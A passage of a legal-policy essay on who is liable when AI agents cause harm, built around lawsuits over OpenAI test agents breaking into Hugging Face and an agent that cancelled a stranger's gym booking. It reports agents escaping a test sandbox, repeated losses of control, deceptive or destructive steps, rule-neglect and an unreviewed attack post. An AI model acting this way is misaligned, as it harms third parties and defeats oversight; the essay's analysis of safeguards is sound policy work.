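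On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, explains that LASST relies on California's computer-crime statute and its Unfair Competition Law. The group wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, not damages. Its founder hopes this would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

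California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). He wants an injunction, an order to end the danger, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has.

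Four days before California sued, four other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

Hugging Face is not a claimant in any of these three cases. It worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI. The cases may therefore lead to injunctions and penalties without settling what a developer owes a business that its agents broke into.

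### Why hacking law fits badly

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, mostly applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and California's version requires them to act knowingly. Neither requires malice, so a student who breaks into a university's computers just to read the exam questions is guilty. If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did, wanting to pass the test would not excuse them.

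But the agents are not legal persons, and the people at OpenAI who started the test apparently didn't know that it would lead to Hugging Face. To get around this, LASST alleges both that the agents accessed the site "knowingly" and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or wilful blindness. The first allegation works only if a court attributes a machine's knowledge to its owner. Wilful blindness requires a human who thought something was very likely true and deliberately avoided finding out. The most useful evidence for that is the alert of 27 June, but it came weeks before the intrusion, and a decision to let a test continue looks more like bad judgment than deliberate avoidance.

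Bad judgment is enough for negligence. OpenAI had weakened its models' refusals, asked them to practise attacks, and knew that they sometimes took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. It could have foreseen that models in such a test might try to get out without predicting the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI can answer that the models had no direct internet access and escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. This is a better defence of the test environment than of the monitoring, because a company that expects unknown flaws has more reason to watch the test closely.

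Hugging Face might find it harder to recover its losses than to prove carelessness. American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak but had suffered no injury or property damage. A company that pays staff and outside experts to investigate an intrusion could face the same objection. The federal hacking statute expressly counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss, but it requires intent. Hugging Face would have a much easier claim under a law that combined the negligence standard of conduct with the hacking statute's definition of loss.

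Public nuisance gives California another option. Like section 1004 of the German Civil Code, nuisance law began with land and lets a court order the defendant to end a harmful condition. The state doesn't have to show that OpenAI wanted anyone hacked. However, in a 2017 case about lead paint, a Californian appeal court required proof that the manufacturers knew of the hazard when they promoted their product. That may be why Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. The other losses of control support his claim that the danger continues. OpenAI's objection to being singled out is a weak defence, but an order against one laboratory would indeed leave its competitors' tests unchanged.

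### The defence that California has abolished

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law's central rule, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend themselves by saying that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to businesses that deploy an agent and to ordinary users, as well as to developers.

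AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anybody strictly liable. The claimant must still prove every element of some other wrong, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. If the gym owner from the fitness class case sued in California, the developer couldn't defend itself by blaming the agent, but it could argue that it took reasonable care and that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

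This limits how much AB 316 can help LASST, which argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI and is "thus responsible". LASST has to prove knowledge because it is part of the offence, so OpenAI does not have to raise a lack of knowledge as a defence. AB 316 could help more in a negligence case, where a developer might otherwise argue that its agent's independent decision broke the chain of causation between careless testing and the harm.

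### What the bills would change

The table compares AB 316 with three proposed texts.

| | Trigger | Who is liable | Who can act | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 | None of its own; removes a defence | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Anyone with a claim under another law | Whatever the other law provides | In force in California |
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, broken warranty, or a dangerous defect | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Individuals, groups of individuals, attorneys general | Damages, injunctions, civil penalties | Senate bill from 2025 |
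| AI Agent Accountability Act | Reckless operation, or a lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Operators and developers | Prosecutors and victims | Criminal penalties and damages | Senate bill from October 2026 |
| ARCH Act | Catastrophic harm caused by a frontier model | Frontier developers | Anyone who suffers the harm, and the state's attorney general | Damages, injunctions, civil penalties | Model text for state legislatures |

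The two Senate bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. In a Senate Judiciary Committee press release, Hawley compared this to parents suing when a defective toy car injures their child.

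The claimant can sue on any of four grounds: negligence in the design, negligence in the warnings, a broken promise about the product, or strict liability. Only strict liability does not require fault. It applies if the developer's product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when sold, even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

How strict the bill is depends on a rather confusing rule about design. A claimant who alleges that a design made the product unreasonably dangerous must prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. Menell and Nimmer proposed a test close to this for copyright. The bill attaches the requirement to the ground for careless design, but the words "unreasonably dangerous" come from the strict liability ground. If a court applies the requirement to both, strict liability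 for a badly designed agent will look much like negligence, because the claimant must show what the developer should have built instead. If a court applies it only to careless design, claimants will prefer strict liability, and judges will have to decide what makes an agent defective with little help from the text. Most failures of an agent are failures of design, so a sponsor who wants strict liability ought to clarify which grounds the requirement covers.

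Other parts of the bill go further than the European directive. Harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, so a customer who paid for a place in a class and lost it to someone else's agent might have a claim. "Design" includes unexpected skills and behaviours, which makes it harder to argue that an agent's surprising conduct is not part of the product. The strict liability ground also covers foreseeable misuse, without the directive's exclusion of unreasonable misuse. A woman whose former partner used an agent to break into her email could argue that the misuse was foreseeable and that the agent was defective because it carried out the request.

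A deployer is liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. It is also liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, and it can then try to recover what it paid from the developer. Developers cannot use their contracts or terms of service to escape these rules.

The bill would nevertheless have done little for Hugging Face. Its liability title mentions harm to businesses, but its section on lawsuits lets only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals sue. The strict liability ground depends on the product's condition when it was sold or distributed, and OpenAI's research prototype was never for sale. An attorney general could still seek an injunction over careless design, though the bill's rule on alternative designs also assumes a sale or distribution.

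#### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley's second bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is directly about hacking. The senators introduced it around 1 October 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. As 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, explains, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and make two groups criminally and civilly liable:

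- operators who recklessly let their agents cause damage or loss by hacking;
- developers who fail to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and who know or should know that their agent is capable of it.

Both rules still require fault. Hawley announced a bill on "reckless design", and recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. But the rule for developers, as 葉 describes it, is closer to negligence, because a company could be liable if it should have known about its agent's abilities, even if it didn't. That threshold is more ordinary for damages but low for a crime, especially if executives could go to prison, as Murphy suggested.

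Nearly every capable coding agent can find and exploit security flaws, and its developer knows this. The condition about knowledge will therefore seldom matter, and most cases will depend on which safeguards were reasonable. In a case about OpenAI's test, a jury would presumably have to consider how the environment was isolated, how the test was monitored, and the decision of 27 June. A negligence case would involve the same evidence, but under the bill a claimant would no longer have to show that a person at OpenAI intended the access. The bill would help a business like Hugging Face most if it also kept the existing statute's broad definition of loss.

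#### Two drafts about third parties

In October, House Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft aims to provide damages for people harmed by emerging AI systems, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A law can make lawsuits easier without making liability strict. For example, the European directive's disclosure orders and presumptions would help a claimant just as much in a negligence case.

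The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet*. The draft, which has one Republican backer, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Liability for "unintended" actions would not require proof of intent, but it might still require proof of negligence.

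#### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, for state legislatures. The act would classify the development of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category American law uses for things like blasting with explosives. Developers would be liable regardless of negligence or intent. Victims would not have to prove a defect, whereas the European directive requires them to. Developers also could not argue in their defence that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

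The act covers companies that have trained a model with more than a proposed 10²⁶ computing operations. Their liability is limited to catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness of at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of something similarly important to the state;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

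All the developers who contributed to a model's dangerous capabilities are jointly liable and can divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that only deploy the model are exempt, as are users, cloud providers and universities, though they remain liable under other laws. Developers cannot shift the cost to their customers by contract. The attorney general can also seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap for violations involving critical infrastructure.

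Deaths and injuries from separate events count together if they occur within twelve months and come from one developer's models. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that could include many unrelated cases. A hundredth death would make the company strictly liable for all of them, but if there were only ninety-nine, each family would have to prove negligence or a defect. A family might not know how many other deaths there were, and the developer would have a strong reason not to help it find out. A lower threshold, or none for deaths, would avoid this problem, but the law would then apply generally rather than only to catastrophes.

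Because the text does not exclude harm that criminals deliberately cause with a model, it comes closest of all these proposals to strict liability for contributing to another person's wrong. A developer could still argue that the criminal, not the model, was the legal cause. If anyone can download a model, its developer is liable for foreseeable harm from any copy or modified version for five years after release, even though the developer cannot recall them.

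The act would cover internal tests, which the AI LEAD Act mostly would not, but the Hugging Face intrusion was probably far below the act's thresholds. For now, the act would not help the gym, its customer or a user whose photographs were deleted.

### Treating the agent's act as the company's own

Some people who discussed the intrusion online proposed a simpler rule, under which whoever deploys an AI would be liable for everything it does, as if they had done it themselves. Where the law requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. The rule would extend to criminal law, much as an American company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf. Supporters argue that the party best able to prevent a harm will reduce it if paperwork cannot excuse that party. LASST has put a similar idea before a court by alleging that OpenAI's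 agents acted "knowingly".

The rule would solve the problem of innocent requests, because the agent's break-in would itself be the wrong. But many lawyers and jurors will doubt that software can intend anything. If they decide it can't, the company won't be liable where the law requires intent, and the rule won't help the victim. A court could instead infer intent from the agent's behaviour, as it does with people. OpenAI's agents looked for a way into Hugging Face, used it and took what they were looking for. If a human had done this, it would be good evidence of intent. The court would then have to decide how far to trust the same inference for a machine.

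The better objection is that developers shouldn't be blamed for what their agents do. It applies to criminal convictions and to punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, because both condemn someone's choice. Compensation doesn't require blame. If a dog bites a neighbour, its owner may have to pay for her stitches without being treated as if he had bitten her himself. Strict civil liability would likewise make OpenAI pay for the intrusion without any inquiry into what its models intended.

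The rule also gives an odd result for ordinary users. If the man who wanted a place in a fitness class counts as the person who deployed the agent, he would be treated as a hacker. If only the developer counts, the rule doesn't usefully address a business that gives an agent far too much access. Critics also pointed out that people could set up a shell company to run their agents, so that the company would be convicted instead of them.

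### The argument in Washington

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on homeland security, held a hearing on rogue agents on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he called agents a product and said that if a recklessly made one shuts down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before and wanted to work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

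Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made the main argument for strict liability at the hearing. He said prosecutors may struggle to use hacking laws because the intent requirement was written for human perpetrators. He thought civil law was more promising, since state courts have adapted old principles of liability to new situations for centuries and the Federal Trade Commission can already act against unfair and deceptive practices. But he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. These positions are consistent if Ryan Calo is right that American courts will not adopt strict liability for AI on their own. Courts could then handle careless developers under existing law, and Congress would be needed only to help victims who cannot prove carelessness.

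Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Rick Scott insisted that the United States must stay competitive, and Joni Ernst insisted that it must keep innovating. This worry is a reason not to burden American companies alone, and the AI LEAD Act partly addresses it. A foreign developer would have to appoint a representative in the United States before offering its system there. If a victim could not reach the developer, the American business using its model could be liable instead. But the act would not help American developers against competitors who sell only abroad.

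Another objection is that Congress doesn't need to act because courts are already working on the question. When the AI LEAD Act appeared, Reason (2025) noted that two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides could soon clarify whether AI companies owe a duty of care. Florida has since filed a broader suit over ChatGPT's safety, in June 2026, which relies on negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, all under existing law (PPC Land, 2026). Waiting for these cases would avoid writing a bad statute in a hurry, but a ruling on a chatbot's conversations with a teenager may offer little guidance on an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer.

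葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defence and transparency. None of the proposals here would ban them, but a company that cannot control what people do with its model might treat five years of strict liability under the ARCH Act as a ban.

The Trump administration would rather leave accountability to existing liability law than write new rules. On 29 September, the day before the hearing, AI executives signed a White House document that makes every company responsible for developing its technology safely and lists controls and audits it should have. Trump called it "morally binding". A victim could not sue a company merely for breaking such a promise. But a company that publicly promises controls it doesn't have may be deceiving its customers. That is already illegal,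 and it is part of what California accuses OpenAI of.

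## What each regime would require of an agent developer

None of these laws and rulings lists the controls an AI agent must have. Courts and legislatures made most of them for auction sites, file hosts, internet providers and manufacturers, so a developer has to work out its duties by analogy. The table shows what each regime requires of a company before and after someone reports a violation to it.

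| Regime | Trigger | Duty before any notice | Duty after notice | Remedy | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German disturber liability, contributors | Contribution to a violation and breach of the duty to check | Usually none for automatic services, apart from cheap precautions | Stop the violation and prevent similar ones | Injunction | Holder of the violated right |
| German disturber liability, direct disturbers | Own conduct causes the violation, and a repeat is likely | Not to cause the violation | Not to repeat it | Injunction; damages only with fault | Holder of the violated right |
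| American contributory copyright liability | Intent, shown by inducement or a tailored service | Not to encourage infringement | None, since knowledge alone is not intent | Damages, injunction | Copyright owners |
| American vicarious copyright liability | Ability to supervise and a direct financial interest | Supervise what the company profits from | The same | Damages, injunction | Copyright owners |
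| Chinese duty of care | Fault, judged largely by missing precautions | Warnings, a complaint form and the industry's usual measures | Stop generating the content and block the prompts behind it | Damages, orders | The person harmed |
| Notice-and-action rules | Storing users' illegal material | Provide a way to complain | Assess the report and remove the material | Lost immunity; fines under some laws | Victims under other laws; regulators |
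| EU product liability | A defect that harms a person, property or private data | Make the product as safe as the public may expect | Repair it while updates are possible, or pay for the harm | Damages | Natural persons |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | Reasonable design and warnings | No separate duty | Damages, injunctions, civil penalties | Individuals, groups of individuals, attorneys general |
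| AI Agent Accountability Act (bill) | No reasonable safeguards against hacking | Build such safeguards | No separate duty | Damages, criminal penalties | Victims, prosecutors |

Even where a report creates no separate legal duty, it can help a later claimant prove that the company knew, or should have known, about the danger.

### The fitness class

The details of the Australian incident affect who might be liable. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, a man it calls Andrew asked his agent to book his morning workouts. The agent got around the gym's limits and reserved classes months ahead. He then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third. He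 asked it to put the other person back, but it couldn't. The story rests largely on Andrew's account, and many readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products.

The agent was OpenClaw, a free open-source program that runs on the user's own device with a model the user chooses (Scientific American, *OpenClaw*). Andrew reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, and Willison (2026) gives the version as Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore developed the model, but volunteers and others wrote the agent software, and Andrew set it up himself.

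Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes dividing responsibility by how much an agent decides for itself, much as British law does for self-driving cars. The user would bear most of the liability for an agent he supervises closely, and developers would bear more as his control decreases. Andrew's agent chose its own method, so this approach would shift liability away from him. It is less useful for choosing between Anthropic, which trained the model to accept or refuse requests, and OpenClaw's programmers, whose software determines which tools the model can use and when it must ask permission.

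Suppose the story is true and happened in each jurisdiction in turn. In Germany, the claimant would be the gym or, more plausibly, the company that runs the booking software. If the court followed the Munich ruling on AI Overviews, Anthropic would be a direct disturber, liable from the first cancellation. But Andrew's computer sent the cancellation, using software that Anthropic did not write, so a court might well treat Anthropic as only a contributor. It would then be liable only if it received a clear report and failed to take reasonable measures. Section 1004 would give the claimant an injunction but no money. The person who lost first place would probably have no claim under that section.

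In China, a developer in Anthropic's position could owe damages from the first cancellation, but only if it was at fault. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading labs usually reject such behaviour. If he is right, a court that compares services with the industry average could count the failure to refuse against the developer. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so a fair court would compare it with models from around that time, or ask whether the company should have corrected it since.

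Nobody copied a work or stored illegal material, so American copyright law and the notice-and-action rules do not apply. The European product liability directive does not cover the losses of the displaced customer or the software company.

Of the American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act fits best, because it would let a hacked business claim damages even for a first incident if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. The developer would have two good arguments against such a claim. First, the hacking statute that the bill amends usually requires at least $5,000 of loss in a year before a victim can sue, and one cancelled reservation costs far less. Second, the statute requires access without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court asked whether the "gates" to a part of a computer were up or down, and software that lets anyone cancel anyone's reservation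 arguably has no gate. Under the AI LEAD Act, the displaced customer could sue as an individual, but she would have to show some harm.

Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of information technology at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the "real risk" was the gym's fragile infrastructure, because the agent only found the flaw faster than a person would have. The software company could probably have prevented the incident more cheaply than anyone else, which would count against it in a claim for damages. This matters less for an injunction, because a householder who leaves his door unlocked can still ask a court to order a trespasser to stay out.

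### The refund fraud

Now suppose a user uses an agent hosted by its developer to order headphones from an online shop through twelve customer accounts. After each delivery, the agent claims the headphones arrived broken, attaches a generated picture of the damage, and asks for a refund. By 1 March, the shop has lost 6,000 euros. It notices the same crack in several pictures, traces the messages to the agent, and sends the developer the order numbers. The developer does nothing, and the user takes another 4,000 euros over the following weeks.

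The user owes the shop all 10,000 euros, but the shop can recover it only if he can be found and can pay. The developer is unlikely to owe any of the first 6,000 because it did not know about the fraud and its agent has many lawful uses. A Chinese court might still hold it liable for that money if it had not taken precautions that similar companies take.

After 1 March the developer's position is much worse. In Germany, section 1004 is hard to apply because the shop has lost money, which is not an absolute right. The shop would have to rely on the criminal ban on fraud, and it is doubtful whether disturber liability extends to contributors in such a case. A claim for damages against the developer as an accomplice may be easier. It requires intent, but accepting the fraud as a possible result is enough. A developer that reads the report and leaves the account open comes close to accepting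 the fraud in this way, and could owe the later 4,000 euros.

An American shop could argue that the developer aided and abetted the fraud, as in *Halberstam*. *Cox* would not block this claim, because it concerns copyright. Twitter won its case in 2023 partly because it knew only in general terms that terrorists used its service, whereas this developer knows about a particular fraud and its agent writes the false claims. The developer would reply that it merely failed to act after the report, and that the Supreme Court gave little weight to inaction. The shop has the better argument, because the developer's servers continue to run the agent.

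A Chinese court would probably treat the ignored report as fault and award the later 4,000 euros. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the developer must assess a report about pictures it stores for the user, but deleting the pictures would not recover the money. The product liability directive again does not compensate a company that has lost only money. The AI Agent Accountability Act covers hacking but not lying to customer service, and the AI LEAD Act does not let businesses sue.

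### Complaints, records and identification

The developer in the fraud case needs a way to receive the shop's report. A complaint form that accepts order numbers or log entries instead of web addresses costs little to set up, though somebody has to investigate the reports. Some will be wrong because a shop mistook an honest customer for a fraudster. The developer can't inspect the headphones, but it can check whether the user told the agent to invent the damage, so it can judge the report better than a file host can judge most copyright notices.

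That check requires records that link an action to an account. *Acting with AI* would require developers or deployers to keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions, approvals and permissions. This is feasible for a hosted agent, whose work already passes through the developer's servers. It is harder for Andrew's agent, because Anthropic could have kept the text that the model received and produced, but the full record of what the agent did was on Andrew's device, where he could delete it. Logs also contain private letters and business secrets, so a developer has to restrict access to the logs and delete them after some time.

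The developer a victim is likely to sue also controls the evidence. *Acting with AI* suggests that courts should hold missing or selective logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them. The EU directive similarly presumes a defect when a developer withholds evidence it must disclose. The Stop Rogue AI Act, proposed in the U.S. Congress, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tamper-proof logs and for inventories of an organisation's agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would pressure companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

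No regime in the table requires agents to identify themselves to websites, but a hosted agent could attach a signature to each request. The signature would name the developer and include a code that only the developer could trace to an account, so a shop could report the code without learning the customer's name. This is technically feasible, but websites would have to support it, and a fraudster would look for an agent that did not sign. Anyone who runs open-source agent software on their own computer can remove the signature.

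### Confirmation and refusal

A confirmation step would probably have prevented the incident at the gym, because Andrew asked for the cancellation to be undone. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already have settings that make them ask before running certain commands. *Acting with AI* notes that these prompts address technical risks. It proposes extending them to any action that is irreversible, affects third parties, costs a significant amount or has legal consequences.

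Recognising such an action can be difficult. Andrew's agent called the cancellation a test, so a supervising program would have to work out what the gym's software does with the command. If the agent asks about every command, people will soon approve without reading. A single permission at the start is not enough either. *Acting with AI* describes an agent whose operator had let it fix software and write a blog. When a maintainer rejected its code in February 2026, it reportedly published an unreviewed personal attack on him. Confirmation would not prevent the refund fraud, because the fraudster would approve every step.

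A model can refuse to cancel a stranger's reservation or to make a false claim about broken headphones, and developers already train models to refuse many illegal requests. But a user can hide the fraud by asking for a picture of cracked headphones in one task and a polite refund request in another, each harmless on its own. To connect the two, the developer would have to look across tasks and perhaps across accounts, which again means reading more of its users' private work.

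Training can also teach agents to neglect rules. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that the usual tests reward agents for completing a task whether or not they followed the rules, so agents learn to neglect whatever the tests do not measure. It introduces MAC-Bench, which puts agents in situations where they can succeed only by breaking a rule and examines every step they take. A month later, *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) reported no known benchmark that systematically tested whether agents obey the law in real use. Until such tests become common, developers and claimants will both find it hard to prove whether an agent's refusals are as good as they should be.

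### Suspension and correction

Suspending the fraudster's account is quick and cheap, and it would have saved the shop most of the later 4,000 euros. He could open another account, so the developer should also check new accounts for his payment details or telephone number. Suspension by one company has limited effect on users of software like OpenClaw, who can connect it to a competitor's model and continue. A warning would be fairer for Andrew, who apparently did not expect what his agent would do.

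The fitness case calls for correction of the model. An order to prevent the same violation from happening again is workable for a file, because a host can search for further copies. For an agent, "the same violation" could mean any of these:

- cancelling another reservation at the same gym;
- cancelling a stranger's reservation anywhere;
- using any website function that the site's owner left open by mistake;
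- getting around any obstacle that the agent should have respected.

A developer could satisfy the narrowest version by blocking the gym's website, but that would protect nobody else. The broadest version describes the real problem, but nobody can say exactly what it forbids. The second version seems most suitable for an order, because a developer can test for compliance and a court can recognise a breach.

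The same command may also be lawful or unlawful depending on who gives it. A filter can recognize a pirated film by its contents, whoever uploads it. But customers cancel their own reservations with the same command that removed a stranger from the waiting list, so a filter on that command would block honest users. The developer has to judge whether the agent had permission, which often only the gym knows.

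A host can also delete a file and confirm that it has gone, but a developer can only make a behaviour rarer. If the corrected agent does the forbidden thing with probability p on each suitable task, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than p, the developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. A rate of one in 100,000 would require about 300,000 tests. If users give the agent ten million such tasks a week, it could still break the order 100 times a week.

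An absolute order would therefore be impossible to obey, although a German court would fine only culpable breaches. An order could instead describe the behaviour, set a maximum failure rate on an agreed set of tests, and require the developer to repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model. Without the repeat tests, the developer could correct one version and then release a successor with the same fault.

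### Openly released weights

All these duties depend on the developer still controlling its model. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's help. Willison reports that Meta, for example, released the weights of Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence in August 2026.

If someone runs such a model on his own computer to commit refund fraud, its developer has no account to suspend and no log to search. The developer cannot add a confirmation step to software someone else wrote, or make the agent identify itself. It can train a better version, but users don't have to install it, and they can retrain the weights to remove the model's refusals. The developer can still accept complaints, publish warnings and stop offering the old version, though copies will remain in circulation.

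The developer can therefore act mainly before release, when it can test what the model will do, train it to refuse harmful requests, and decide whether to publish the weights. A regime that relies on notices requires almost nothing of the developer at that stage. The EU directive and the AI LEAD Act, however, apply to the model's condition at release, although the directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

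Open agent software can run on a closed model. Andrew's OpenClaw program was open, but Anthropic ran the model behind it and could have refused the task or closed his account. Many businesses also run open models on their own servers and sell access to them. Such a business can keep logs, receive complaints and suspend users, so courts could place most of the later duties on it. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share of the liability if their choices contribute to the harm. When people run an open model themselves, nobody performs these duties.

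### The Reasonable Agent Standard

A developer that wants to avoid negligence needs to know which combination of safeguards a court would accept. *Acting with AI*, by Yiheng Yao of Stanford University, proposes an answer called the Reasonable Agent Standard. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan together. Two people who paint a house together fit their plans to each other, respond to what the other does, and both know what they are trying to do. Yao does not think that an AI agent shares a plan in this full sense, but its behaviour can give users that impression. The standard asks developers to build in what real cooperation would provide:

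1. The agent describes a high-risk action and gets confirmation before taking it.
2. It shows its sources and how uncertain it is when somebody may rely on its advice.
3. It checks during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted.
4. The company keeps tamper-evident logs.

After an incident, a court would use the logs to examine the step that caused harm. It would ask whether the user had set a goal, whether the step was a means to that goal, whether the agent had permission, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. Andrew had asked to move up the list, and removing somebody was a means to that end. Yao would compare Andrew to a customer who hires an independent contractor and lets the contractor choose the method. Such a customer is usually not liable for the contractor's wrongful methods, so responsibility would move to the developer or deployer that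 let the agent act without limits. If an agent instead adopts a goal that nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

A practical advantage of the standard is that a judge can establish whether an agent has a confirmation step more easily than whether a neural network behaved reasonably. But a company could install all four features and implement each one badly. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard, that users may get used to confirmation prompts, that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm them, and that people may try to get around the checks.

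A deeper problem is that the standard mostly protects the user's plan. In the refund fraud, the agent follows that plan, the user confirms each step, and the log is complete, so the developer might meet the standard even though the shop loses its money. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds the same gap in computer science generally, where researchers have given much attention to making an agent do what its user wants and too little to the third parties it deals with.

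### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, start from those third parties. They want agents to refuse both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Such an agent would refuse to commit the refund fraud because the order is illegal, and would leave the stranger on the waiting list because the means are illegal. They call the opposite an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would not benefit its user. They expect a market for henchmen, partly because many ordinary people would not mind an agent that broke the law in small ways for them.

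Despite its name, the proposal would not require agents to obey every law perfectly, and they could sometimes take an action that might turn out to be illegal. Obeying the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law matters most. The authors think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure when the law should require law-following agents in other settings, so it is not clear that they would impose the duty on a consumer product like Andrew's.

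Legislators could place duties on those who develop, possess, deploy or use an agent. *Law-Following AI* gives sample wordings that range from a developer's duty to take reasonable care to a deployer's strict liability if the agent is not law-following. Strict liability would make the deployer liable without fault for a machine's behaviour, including in cases where secondary liability fails because the request to the agent was innocent.

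*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) would also place legal duties on the agent itself, without giving it any rights. It bases this on ordinary agency law, in which an employee must disobey an illegal order and is liable if he obeys it. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike an employee, has no money to pay a fine and no reason to fear dismissal. In practice, the developer would have to build an agent that meets these duties.

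Many laws require intent or knowledge, which are hard to attribute to a machine. *Law-Following AI* suggests that a court could infer them from an agent's instructions, written reasoning and behaviour. Alternatively, the law could require only that the agent did the forbidden thing when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm. Mukherjee and Chang make a related proposal that keeps liability with people. They would treat an AI system's pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent and its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and use its safety design to judge whether the humans behind it took enough care.

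More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports several objections raised there. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and an agent that never breaks a law would in effect enforce some laws that have long been ignored. Somebody also has to decide whether the agent should read a statute literally or according to its purpose, and the developer's choice would apply to millions of people at once. An agent might also learn to refuse men more often than women because men commit more violent crime, and refusing them on that basis could be illegal discrimination.

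Lack of legal knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle. The workshop report notes that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B three years earlier. Knowing the facts is harder, since an agent can know the law on unauthorised access thoroughly and still not know whether a gym meant to leave a function open. A model that knows a rule also may not follow it, because current training methods do not reliably produce the behaviour developers want.

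Since no agent will obey perfectly, courts would still need to decide how many failures are too many. Under one proposal in the workshop report, an AI's conduct would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same kind of thing. This standard would be strict for class bookings, because people hardly ever remove strangers from a waiting list. But once agents make most of the bookings, the average will mostly reflect their own failure rate, and an agent could meet the standard by being no worse than other agents.

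## Whether such liability would make agents safer

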